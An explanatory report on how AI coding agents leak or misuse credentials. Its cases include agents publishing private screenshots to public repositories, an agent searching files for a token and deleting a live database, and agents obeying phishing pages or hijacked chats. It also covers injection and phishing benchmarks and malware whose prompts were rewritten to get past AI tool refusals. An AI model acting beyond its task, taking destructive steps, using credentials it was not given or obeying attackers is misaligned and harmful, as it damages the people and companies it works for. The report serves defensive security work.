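Agents can also leak product information by using a developer's credentials in ways the developer did not expect. In September 2026, the security vendor Glow reported that coding agents had put more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts "over 300" affected organisations, and *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) puts the number at 343. Glow did not name them but says they include a frontier AI lab and one of the world's largest technology companies.

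The leaks began when developers who had changed how a page looked asked agents to attach before-and-after screenshots for reviewers. GitHub lets people attach images to a review through a web browser, but the agents used typed commands, which could not attach them. Some agents instead put the images in a public repository and linked to them.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5 on a version of Minesweeper. The agent noted that reviewers had to be able to see the images and that the private repository could contain only the game's one file. It created a public repository to meet both requirements. Nobody had told it that the images must be kept private, though most developers would have assumed they should be.

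At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images showed a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill within a week and were using it on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings of the product, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. If agents did the same at the engineer's employer, each review would publish more of the design of next year's product.

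The companies had little chance of noticing. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own GitHub username, outside the employer's control. Software that looks for leaked secrets mostly reads text, so it would miss a password in a picture. Glow doesn't say that anyone misused the images, and it counted only what it could find. Glow sells software for monitoring AI tools on staff computers, which might have caught this, but anyone can check for public repositories without buying anything.

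### The PocketOS deletion

In the PocketOS case, an agent used a credential to destroy data. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

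1. The agent ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single command with the token. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

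The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old, so he spent the day helping clients rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote his account while the data was still missing. Railway later recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the recovery. Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster-recovery backups elsewhere.

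Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token could do far more than manage domains. Crane says Railway did not offer tokens with narrower permissions, though users had been asking for them for years. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but admits that it was not obvious which to choose and that the easiest path gave too much access.

Even the narrower tokens might not have prevented the database's deletion. They are limited to a particular project and can be limited to one environment, such as staging, but Abdelwahab doesn't say that they limit which actions are allowed. If Crane had needed to manage domains for the live service, a token for that environment might still have been able to delete the live volume. To rule that out, he needed a token that could only change domains.

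When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what happened, because an explanation a model writes afterwards may not match what led to the command. The command, which Crane and Railway both published, is much better evidence.

The agent also listed instructions it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. As quoted, that instruction covers git commands, not storage volumes, but it clearly applied here too. Crane had a strong grievance against both suppliers, but he is right that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". An instruction makes a bad command less likely, whereas Railway's server could have refused to run it.

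Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect at once. The delay would have helped here, and Railway has since applied it to those commands too. Railway also promotes its own connection for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of actions. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted action at the wrong time or on the wrong project.

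An engineer who mistakes the live database for the test copy can also delete it, and Crane's case doesn't show whether agents do so more often. But when the agent lacked a suitable token, it searched the files for one and carried on. An engineer would probably have asked a colleague for a token, and the colleague might have asked why.

### Reading and acting beyond the task

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which a coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file and collected all the computer's environment variables instead. The assistant admitted leaking production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system after reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. The case appears to come from NordLayer, a security vendor, and the assistant's admission has the same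 weakness as the one at PocketOS.

Udinmwen attributes the repetition to agents' lack of institutional memory. A person told once not to open the password file will usually remember, but an agent may begin its next session without that warning in its context. The engineer could put the warning in the instruction file, but the agent might not follow it. It would be safer to give the agent the one setting it needs and keep the rest of the file where the agent cannot read it.

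OpenAI has reported that models in training used leaked keys. It has also reported that models under evaluation used stolen credentials at Hugging Face, and by late September 2026 it was investigating a growing number of unauthorised actions by its agents, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (2026). These models used credentials that nobody had given them for the work, so an employer that carefully limits the token it issues to an agent can still be at risk if a more powerful token is stored in a nearby file.

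### Matching the remedy to the fault

*AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) sorts agent incidents into the categories that companies use for people: accidental, negligent and collusive. These categories help explain why an agent belongs in an insider-risk programme, but they are less useful for deciding what to fix, because two accidents can need different repairs. To choose a fix, a company should ask whether the agent made an error, had too much permission, or acted beyond its task.

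An error is a wrong step in work that somebody asked for, such as copying a live key into new code. Someone other than the agent may have made the error, as when a skill's author left in the line that prints a token. Errors will keep happening, so the remedy is to catch them or make them reversible. A scanner can check each commit for secrets before it leaves the engineer's laptop, and delaying deletions gives people time to notice a mistake.

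Over-broad permission is a fault in the credential that exists before the agent does anything, so whoever issues the credential has to fix it by narrowing what the credential allows. A more careful agent is less likely to use the extra permissions, but the next agent, or a thief, could still use them.

An agent acts beyond its task when it does something nobody asked for, like creating a public repository or searching unrelated files for a token. To prevent this, the company needs a limit that the agent cannot change, such as an approval step for serious actions or a vault that keeps other credentials out of the files the agent can read. Telling the agent to stay on task is worth doing but is not enough on its own, since the rules PocketOS gave its agent did not stop it.

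PocketOS had all three faults, and each remedy would have solved only part of the problem. A 48-hour delay would have saved the data but not stopped the command, and the rental companies' Saturday morning might still have been disrupted while someone restored the volume. If the token could only manage domains, the command would have failed, but the agent might then have looked for another token. An approval step would have worked only if the person reviewing the command noticed that a string of letters and numbers referred to the live database.

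A company that misjudges the fault can waste effort on a remedy that doesn't fix it. After reading about PocketOS, the engineer's employer might require her to approve every command her agent runs. That could well prevent a deletion, but it would not prevent a leak through a log, because she would see only that the agent was about to run the reminder script, not that the script prints a token.

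## How outsiders trick an agent into giving up credentials

Anyone can email a company, fill in its support form or file a bug report. If an agent at the booking-software company reads those messages while running under the engineer's login, a stranger who influences the agent can use her access.

This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the agent in place of the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes three ways agents differ from the classic case. First, an agent's decisions depend on the text in its context and can vary from one run to the next, whereas a compiler follows fixed rules. Second, authority over the agent is spread across the user, the company running it, other agents and outside services. Third, the attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email instead of as an explicit command.

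In one example from the paper, a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only permission to read. One email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the job to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only limit. The second agent holds a valid credential, so the payment service makes the payment. The service can confirm which program is calling, but it can't detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email.

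Researchers use the term "confused deputy" for two problems that need different remedies. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the deputy is an agent that opens something for a user who has no right to see it. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them because it can access the personnel database. Hardy's remedy works here because the agent can act with the permissions of whoever is asking. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), the deputy is an agent that an attacker manipulates through text it reads. Matching the agent's permissions to the user's does not help there, because the engineer is allowed to open the settings file requested in the hidden line of the bug report. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the agent in such cases is unsure what the user intended, not which user it serves.

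### Planted instructions and false identities

Prompt injection adds an instruction that the user never gave, but a phisher can leave the user's task unchanged and lie only about who is asking for the information.

Suppose the engineer's agent opens an email that seems to come from the company's text-messaging service and asks her to verify the account. The link leads to a fake copy of the service's login page. Logging in is a normal part of managing the account, and the page contains no hidden instructions for a filter to detect, so the agent has to check who will receive the password before entering it.

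An attacker can also take over the channel a user gives orders through. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can control through a messaging app. They assumed that the attacker had already taken over the owner's messaging account and that the agent had full access to the owner's computer. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed to display a token on the computer's own screen, on the grounds that this was safer than sending it in the chat. After a reset cleared its context, the agent sent the attacker a screenshot showing the token.

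Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells software for controlling agents' access. Their write-up shows that such leaks can happen, but not how often, because it describes selected tests without giving success rates. In another test, an agent disclosed a refresh token in the chat, then immediately and correctly warned that the leaked token should be revoked.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

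Developers report injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI (2026) used 1,810 attacks collected by the AI security company Gray Swan. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools, and tried to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. OpenAI estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

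Injections succeed much more often when they arrive in material the agent reads than when someone types them into the chat. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's October 2026 tests. About one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect attacks therefore succeeded. The indirect rate matters more to the engineer's employer because its agents read emails and bug reports from strangers. Cross also cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an indirect injection could extract data without the user doing anything.

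Published attack success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts and on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

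If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The lower figure suggests that some targets resisted repeated attempts, while others failed quickly. A company can't easily tell which of its tasks are vulnerable, and an attacker can keep sending emails at almost no cost.

Newer models do better in these tests. Anthropic says that, when it published the model card for Mythos 5, the model had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on an external Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI tested how models respond to a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, although Astra interacted with the board in 27%. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% is not the failure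 rate to expect in ordinary use.

Low rates can also mean that a test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already did so well on commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model to find new attacks. An agent that resists nearly every known injection may still fail against a new one.

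An agent that resists prompt injection may still fall for phishing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against direct injection and a higher one when attacks came through tools and outside content. In a separate phishing test, GPT-5.6 Luna gave account details to the wrong page in about half of the cases where the user had asked it to sign in. The tests are too different to compare closely, but a company should not assume that an agent with a low failure rate against injection can spot a fake login page.

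### Testing agents with fake login pages

That phishing result comes from *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the University of Central Florida, built a closed simulation of 15 invented services, including banks, shops and government offices. They gave agents made-up passwords, identity records, and financial and medical details. The agents could open pages and submit logins and other forms.

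Seven models took the test in two main settings:

- **Directed sign-in.** The user supplies a link and asks the agent to log in to a named service. There were 512 cases.
- **Inbox triage.** The agent has the details of all the user's accounts and sorts through an inbox. Nobody asks it to log in anywhere. There were 256 cases.

Half the cases in each setting were phishing. Each phishing case had a legitimate counterpart with the same service, style of request and security guidance, but with the genuine address. The researchers counted a leak only when an agent submitted account information to an unauthorised page, regardless of how the agent described its own behaviour. They counted a legitimate task as incomplete if the agent submitted no form. The table shows averages over three runs.

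| Model | Sign-in: phishing cases leaked | Sign-in: legitimate tasks undone | Inbox: phishing cases leaked | Inbox: legitimate tasks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
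| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Every model leaked in both settings. An agent that gave away a password often also completed the "verification" page that followed, giving away identity and financial details.

Opus 4.8 did very little in the inbox setting, which makes it look almost safe there. It may deserve some credit for this caution. The user had asked it to sort the inbox, so leaving the logins to the user was not obviously a failure. Those tasks did go undone, but that does not show that the agent made the wrong choice each time.

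### Why unencrypted pages fooled agents most

Each phishing case contained one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled domain, a bare numerical address, or branding that didn't match the service in the page's address. Agents most often missed an unencrypted connection. In the sign-in setting, this sign had the highest leak rate for six of the seven models. Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 90.6% of these cases, compared with 9.4% of those with a misspelled domain.

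The domain on the unencrypted pages was correct, but the address began with "http" instead of "https". Without the "s", the browser neither encrypts the password in transit nor verifies that the page comes from the domain's owner. Someone who controls the network can read the password or substitute their own page. Ahmed and colleagues found that when agents checked an address at all, they compared only the domain name and ignored whether the connection was encrypted.

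The benchmark counts every password sent to the right domain without encryption as a leak, although this is arguably not phishing, since the password may well reach only the right company. Excluding these cases would lower Opus 4.8's sign-in leak rate from 31.2% to about 23% and Sonnet 5's from 19.9% to about 10%. Both models would still give passwords to impostors far too often for unsupervised work.

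The same weakness limited the best defence in the study, a tool that compared an address with the service's official domain. With this tool, both Claude models leaked credentials in 12.5% of sign-in cases. Unencrypted pages made up the same share of cases, so the models probably caught nearly everything else. Software around the agent could refuse to send a password over an unencrypted connection, whether or not the model noticed the problem.

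### What helped and what only made agents timid

Telling an agent to act safely and use good judgement did very little. In the sign-in setting, GPT-5-mini's leak rate went from 71.9% to 70.3%, and Opus 4.8's rose from 46.9% to 53.6%. Giving the agent the service's official domain and telling it to compare that with the site's domain before entering a password was much more effective. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the share of legitimate tasks it left undone fell from 25.0% to 1.6%. All seven models leaked less, and five also completed more legitimate work.

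An agent that has never seen a service's real address can only guess whether a link is genuine. Once it has the address, it can reject fake pages and use real ones with more confidence. The engineer's employer could easily give its agents a list of the official domains of the few dozen services they use, but it would have to keep the list up to date.

Requests for caution reduced leaks but left more legitimate tasks undone. With a neutral request, GPT-5-mini leaked credentials in 59.9% of phishing cases and completed every legitimate task. When the user asked it to check the link before signing in, it leaked them in only 9.4% of phishing cases but left 46.9% of legitimate tasks undone. Surprisingly, six of the seven models also leaked less when users said they were in a hurry than with a neutral request, perhaps because urgency is a familiar feature of scams.

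If the user has a real bill to pay, refusing a phishing link also leaves it unpaid. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran more cases in which the user had a genuine task and the agent could find the genuine address in the stored account details or an earlier email. They counted a recovery when the agent logged in at that address without giving anything to the fake one.

GPT-5-mini recovered most often, in 27.7% of the 672 cases where recovery was possible. Its rate was 38.1% when the stored details contained the full address and 17.3% when it had to work the address out from an old email. It also leaked in 10.4% of the 672 cases. Opus 4.8 never leaked or recovered, but it flagged the problem in 722 of the 768 cases in the wider set. Many employers would prefer that to an agent that tries to finish the job and sometimes gives away a password.

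### Five hundred sign-in requests

The rates are easier to judge as numbers of requests. Suppose Opus 4.8 handles 500 requests at the engineer's company that involve signing in to a service, and 10 are phishing. The table applies the model's rates in different conditions to the 10 phishing requests and the 490 legitimate ones.

| Rates used | Phishing requests that leak, of 10 | Legitimate requests that fail, of 490 |
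|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, average of all conditions | 3.1 | 32 |
| Sign-in, no security guidance | 4.7 | 92 |
| Sign-in, official domain supplied | 1.2 | 0 |
| Inbox triage, average of all conditions | 0.2 | 433 |

At the inbox rates, the company would avoid about three leaks, but about 400 more legitimate requests would fail. One leaked password to the customer database could easily do more harm than 400 failed logins. But staff would then have to handle most logins themselves, and they would face the same phishing emails. Supplying the official domain looks like a much better option, at least on these figures.

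Real mail might lead to more leaks than these tests did, or fewer. The researchers used the eight warning signs equally often, whereas a real attacker would favour whichever worked. They also invented the services, so a model could not recognise a domain from its training, as it might with a well-known bank. The agents had no spam filter and saw only a page's address, text and form fields.

The models will change too. Anthropic had already released an upgrade to Opus 4.8 by the time the study appeared, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The comparison between conditions will probably stay useful longer than the rates, because any agent needs a reliable way to determine where a password belongs.

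### Malware that used developers' own AI tools

In the s1ngularity attack of August 2025, criminals used AI tools already on developers' computers to look for credentials. They published malicious updates to popular packages, including nx, on npm, a public library of code that programmers build on. A script in the updates ran as soon as a developer installed one, so an engineer could trigger it during routine work. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), which dates the incident to mid-September, says the attackers stole thousands of developer credentials.

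The script checked for command-line AI tools from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Amazon (Q). If it found one, it prompted the tool to search the computer and list files likely to contain secrets, such as GitHub and npm tokens, cloud service keys and server login keys. The attackers didn't need to know how each developer organised their files, because the AI tool could adapt its search to each computer.

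The method was unreliable. Paul McCarty, a researcher at the security company Safety, found at least four versions of the prompt in successive updates, which suggests that the attackers kept rewriting it to get past refusals and obtain better lists. In his own tests, the tools' safeguards sometimes failed and the tools carried out the search. Okta does not say how many of the stolen credentials the AI tools helped find.

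The attack is a weaker example of a confused deputy than a malicious email would be. The script was already running on the developer's computer and could probably have read many of the same files itself, so the AI tool mainly helped it search more skillfully. Uninstalling the tool would have removed that help but left the malware and the keys in place. Developers who kept fewer working keys in ordinary files had less to lose, whichever program searched them.

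## Limiting what an AI system can reach

The s1ngularity malware could use whatever the developer's AI tool could open, and so can a hidden line in an email. A company can't prevent every such trick, but it can decide beforehand how much an agent can open and for how long. Suppose the engineer at the booking-software company again asks an agent why the reminders go out an hour late. The agent has to read one code repository and look up delivery records at the text-messaging service. Its requests could pass through eight controls, roughly in this order:

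| Control | What goes in | What comes out | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent's own account, linked to the person using it | A request that names both | Misuse of access the agent is meant to have |
| Narrow scope | The actions and data the task needs | A token that permits only those | Harm within the scope |
| Short-lived token | A time limit | A token that stops working within minutes | Theft and use before it expires |
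| Vault | A request with no credential in it | The same request with the credential added, sent only to the approved service | A harmful request to that service |
| Policy check | The proposed action and its details | Permission, refusal or referral to a person | A harmful action that the rules permit |
| Human approval | A description of the action | Yes or no | A careless or misinformed yes |
| Limits on outgoing connections | A destination | A connection or a refusal | A leak through a permitted destination |
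| Logs without secrets | Each request, decision and result | A record that is safe to keep | The action itself, which the log only records |

### Instructions and restrictions

An engineer could write "read only the reminders repository and never delete anything" in an agent's instruction file. This takes a minute, and the model will usually comply, but nothing enforces the instruction. If the agent has a read-only token, the server that holds the code refuses any deletion, whether the attempt results from the model's own reasoning or from someone else's instructions.

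*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

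Instructions are still useful, because no permission setting can express everything the engineer wants. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends both instructions that clearly state the scope of the task and access restricted to what the task needs. The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they say the practices may also suit companies that deploy them. They advise designing controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

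An agent may soon get around a restriction that has a gap in it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to try another route when a user refuses a request. The agent at PocketOS similarly tried another route when it lacked a suitable token.

### Acting as the user or as itself

An agent that runs under an engineer's login has all her access, and the logs record its actions as hers. If a clinic's records were deleted, her employer might be unable to tell whether she or the agent did it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, describes giving agents personal or company credentials as a common practice that makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

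The company could give the agent its own account instead of sharing the engineer's. An administrator could then tell their actions apart in the logs and shut off the agent without locking the engineer out. However, an agent that many people share may have more access than some of them do. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every change.

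The third option is delegation, in which the agent acts on behalf of a particular person and its token names both of them. The service can then require both to have permission for an action. Under that rule, the agent can't open the customer database for an engineer if either of them lacks access to it.

A delegation token names both the user and the agent, so it also satisfies two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends running an agent's tools in the user's context, according to Kenney and colleagues. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, "bound to and by" the identity of whoever operates it. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also treats agents as distinct identities.

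For most work, delegation is the best of these options, but it doesn't stop prompt injection. Nor does it stop an agent from combining records that a user is allowed to see individually into an answer that she perhaps should not see. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST paper, lists this problem of combined records among its questions for industry. An overnight job has no user to act for, so it needs its own account and a named person responsible for it.

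On a laptop, a separate identity gives little protection if the agent can still read the engineer's files. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, where they can execute code without access to the rest of the machine. The company could put the reminders code in the sandbox and leave out the home directory, where the engineer keeps her other keys.

### What a 15-minute token changes

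Suppose the company gives its agents an administrator key that covers all 200 of its repositories and lasts 90 days. It could instead issue a read-only token that covers one repository and lasts 15 minutes.

| | Administrator key | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 90 days, or 129,600 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Average time left if stolen at a random moment | 45 days | 7.5 minutes |
| Repositories | 200 | 1 |
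| Actions | Read, change, delete and manage access | Read |

The token expires 8,640 times sooner and opens one repository instead of 200. Multiplying those figures doesn't measure how much safer the company is, because most of the damage from a theft can happen in the first few minutes. The thief at Cloudflare copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes.

A thief who uses the narrow token before it expires can still copy the whole reminders repository, including its history. The company can't make that source code secret again. If a developer once committed the customer database password and nobody has changed it since, the thief can also get into the database long after the token has expired. The thief can't use the token to delete code, insert a malicious change or open the other 199 repositories.

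A short expiry time helps most when someone finds a copy of the token long after it was issued. If the agent prints the token in a log, the token will have expired by the time someone reads the log the next day, but the administrator key would probably still work.

Short-lived tokens can lose much of their benefit if the agent can renew them without further checks. If it can get a new token every 15 minutes, an attacker who controls the agent has access for as long as it runs. Whatever requests the tokens also has to prove its identity, often with a longer-lived credential that someone could steal. The company should therefore issue new tokens only while the task is still open. NIST also suggests Demonstrating Proof of Possession as a defence against token theft.

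A token's scope is harder to set than its lifetime. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can apply least privilege to an agent whose actions it can't fully predict. The reminders might be late because of a time-zone error in a shared library in a different repository. Letting the agent request a second narrow token would be better than giving it access to all 200 repositories in case it needs one. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request specific permissions instead of a broad, fixed scope.

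An agent can go beyond its task even when its access is well scoped. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked without leaving the permitted workspace. An agent allowed to edit an app's reminder code to fix a delay could also rewrite the text of every reminder.

### Keeping the credential out of the model's view

A vault lets the agent use the messaging service without ever holding its key:

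1. An administrator stores the key in the vault and links it to the service's address. Together these form what Kenney and colleagues call a connector.
2. The agent asks for the delivery records and names the connector, but includes no key.
3. Software outside the agent's environment adds the key and sends the request to that address only.
4. The agent receives the records.

A hidden instruction can still tell the agent to reveal the key, but the agent has no key to reveal.

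Kenney and colleagues tested a vault of this kind, their own company's Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. They ran two experiments, each of which gave code in a sandbox access to a single connector. One connector was for FRED, an economic-data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other was for GitHub. The experiments consisted of 16 probes, and the researchers set the expected result of each in advance.

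The researchers looked for the credential where an intruder would. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables held a recognisable secret, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. The researchers also tested whether the vault would send a credential to the wrong place. They called three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and no credential came back. OpenAI's API rejected a request for lack of authentication even while the GitHub connector was attached.

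A sandbox with no internet connection would also have leaked nothing, so the researchers had to show that the vault could add credentials to requests. GitHub accepted a request from code that contained no credential, which meant the vault had added one.

All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connector did not work. The vault put the key in a header, a labelled field sent with the request, but FRED requires it in the web address. FRED rejected the request and nothing leaked. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure doesn't change the result for the 16 probes. A failure like this could still lead to a leak, because an engineer who can't get her data through the vault may paste the key into the chat.

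Sixteen probes of one set-up can show that the design works there, but not how often it would fail elsewhere. The tests did not cover cases where a website redirects a request to another address or an attacker controls the approved service.

They also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings, so the highest possible score is 25.

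| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| A credential goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| The agent's code finds a credential where it runs | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has too much permission | 20 | 15 |
| Someone reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| A log or error message exposes a secret | 16 | 8 |
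| Someone sets up a connector wrongly | 9 | 6 |

People who work for the vault's maker assigned these scores by judgment rather than measurement, so a drop from 25 to 4 doesn't mean that the danger fell by 84%. The order of the results is more informative than the numbers.

The score for pasted secrets falls furthest, but only if people use the vault. An engineer who no longer needs to paste a key can still do so, so Kenney and colleagues also advise companies to detect and block credentials in chat messages and offer a one-click connector instead. NIST warns that an agent can even ask the user for credentials, such as a password, through a feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, although the protocol's specification warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

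Prompt injection still has a score of 12 because an attacker who can't steal the key can still get the agent to make a harmful request, and the vault will add the key to it. The researchers only assessed this remaining risk, and they say that running an established set of injection attacks against the vault would measure it.

The score for excessive permission falls only from 20 to 15, since storing an administrator key in a vault does not reduce what the key can do. Each score is the product of two ratings from 1 to 5, so 20 must be 4 times 5 and 15 must be 3 times 5. The researchers presumably lowered one rating by one point.

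### Checking each action

A policy check compares each action the agent proposes with a fixed set of rules before the agent can take it. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking details such as the destination, the type of request, the amount of data and whether the user is entitled to it. The check has to run every time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

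*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage check on an agent's actions. Rules that forbid actions apply first and always override the others. Rules that permit low-risk actions apply next, and a person decides on anything that remains. The designer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The engineer's company might forbid the agent to delete a repository, let it read code and run tests, and require her approval before it texts a patient.

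The rules are easy to apply once it is clear what an action will do, but that can be hard to determine. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to label each tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 unfamiliar tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones, the program matched human reviewers on the main action for 90% but on the complete set of actions for only 69%. If it fails to label a tool as deleting something, the rule against deletion may never apply. The program also relies on each tool's name, description and list of inputs, which a dishonest developer could make misleading.

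A rule that lets an agent run a command also allows any code that the command runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. The service that holds the data is therefore usually the best place to enforce the most important rules. For example, a database can block all deletions from the agent's account without having to recognise every command that might lead to one.

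### Asking a person first

Some actions, such as deletion, payment and publication, are too damaging or too hard to undo for a rule to approve automatically. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the joint guidance recommends keeping human approval for high-impact actions.

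The main objection to approval is that people stop reading the requests. NIST compares this to an attack in which thieves send someone so many login requests that they eventually accept one. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups. Users who turned approval off could otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

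Yan's experiment gives reason for caution about using standing rules to reduce the number of prompts. Yan recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information.

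The third group's rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but gave the weakest protection, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the model. Members of the group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

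The 140 rules belonged to 35 people with four rules each, who faced 245 unrequested actions in total and let through about 60% of them. The 20-point difference implies that people who judged every action still let through roughly 40%. Participants had nothing of their own at stake, and security staff might well do better, but a company shouldn't treat approval as a reliable barrier.

The wording of an approval prompt probably matters as much as the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of these prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. A prompt that reads "delete the live bookings database; this cannot be undone" would let the engineer judge the consequences of approving it. Some tools have the user approve a whole plan instead of each step, which reduces interruptions but requires trusting the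 agent to follow the plan.

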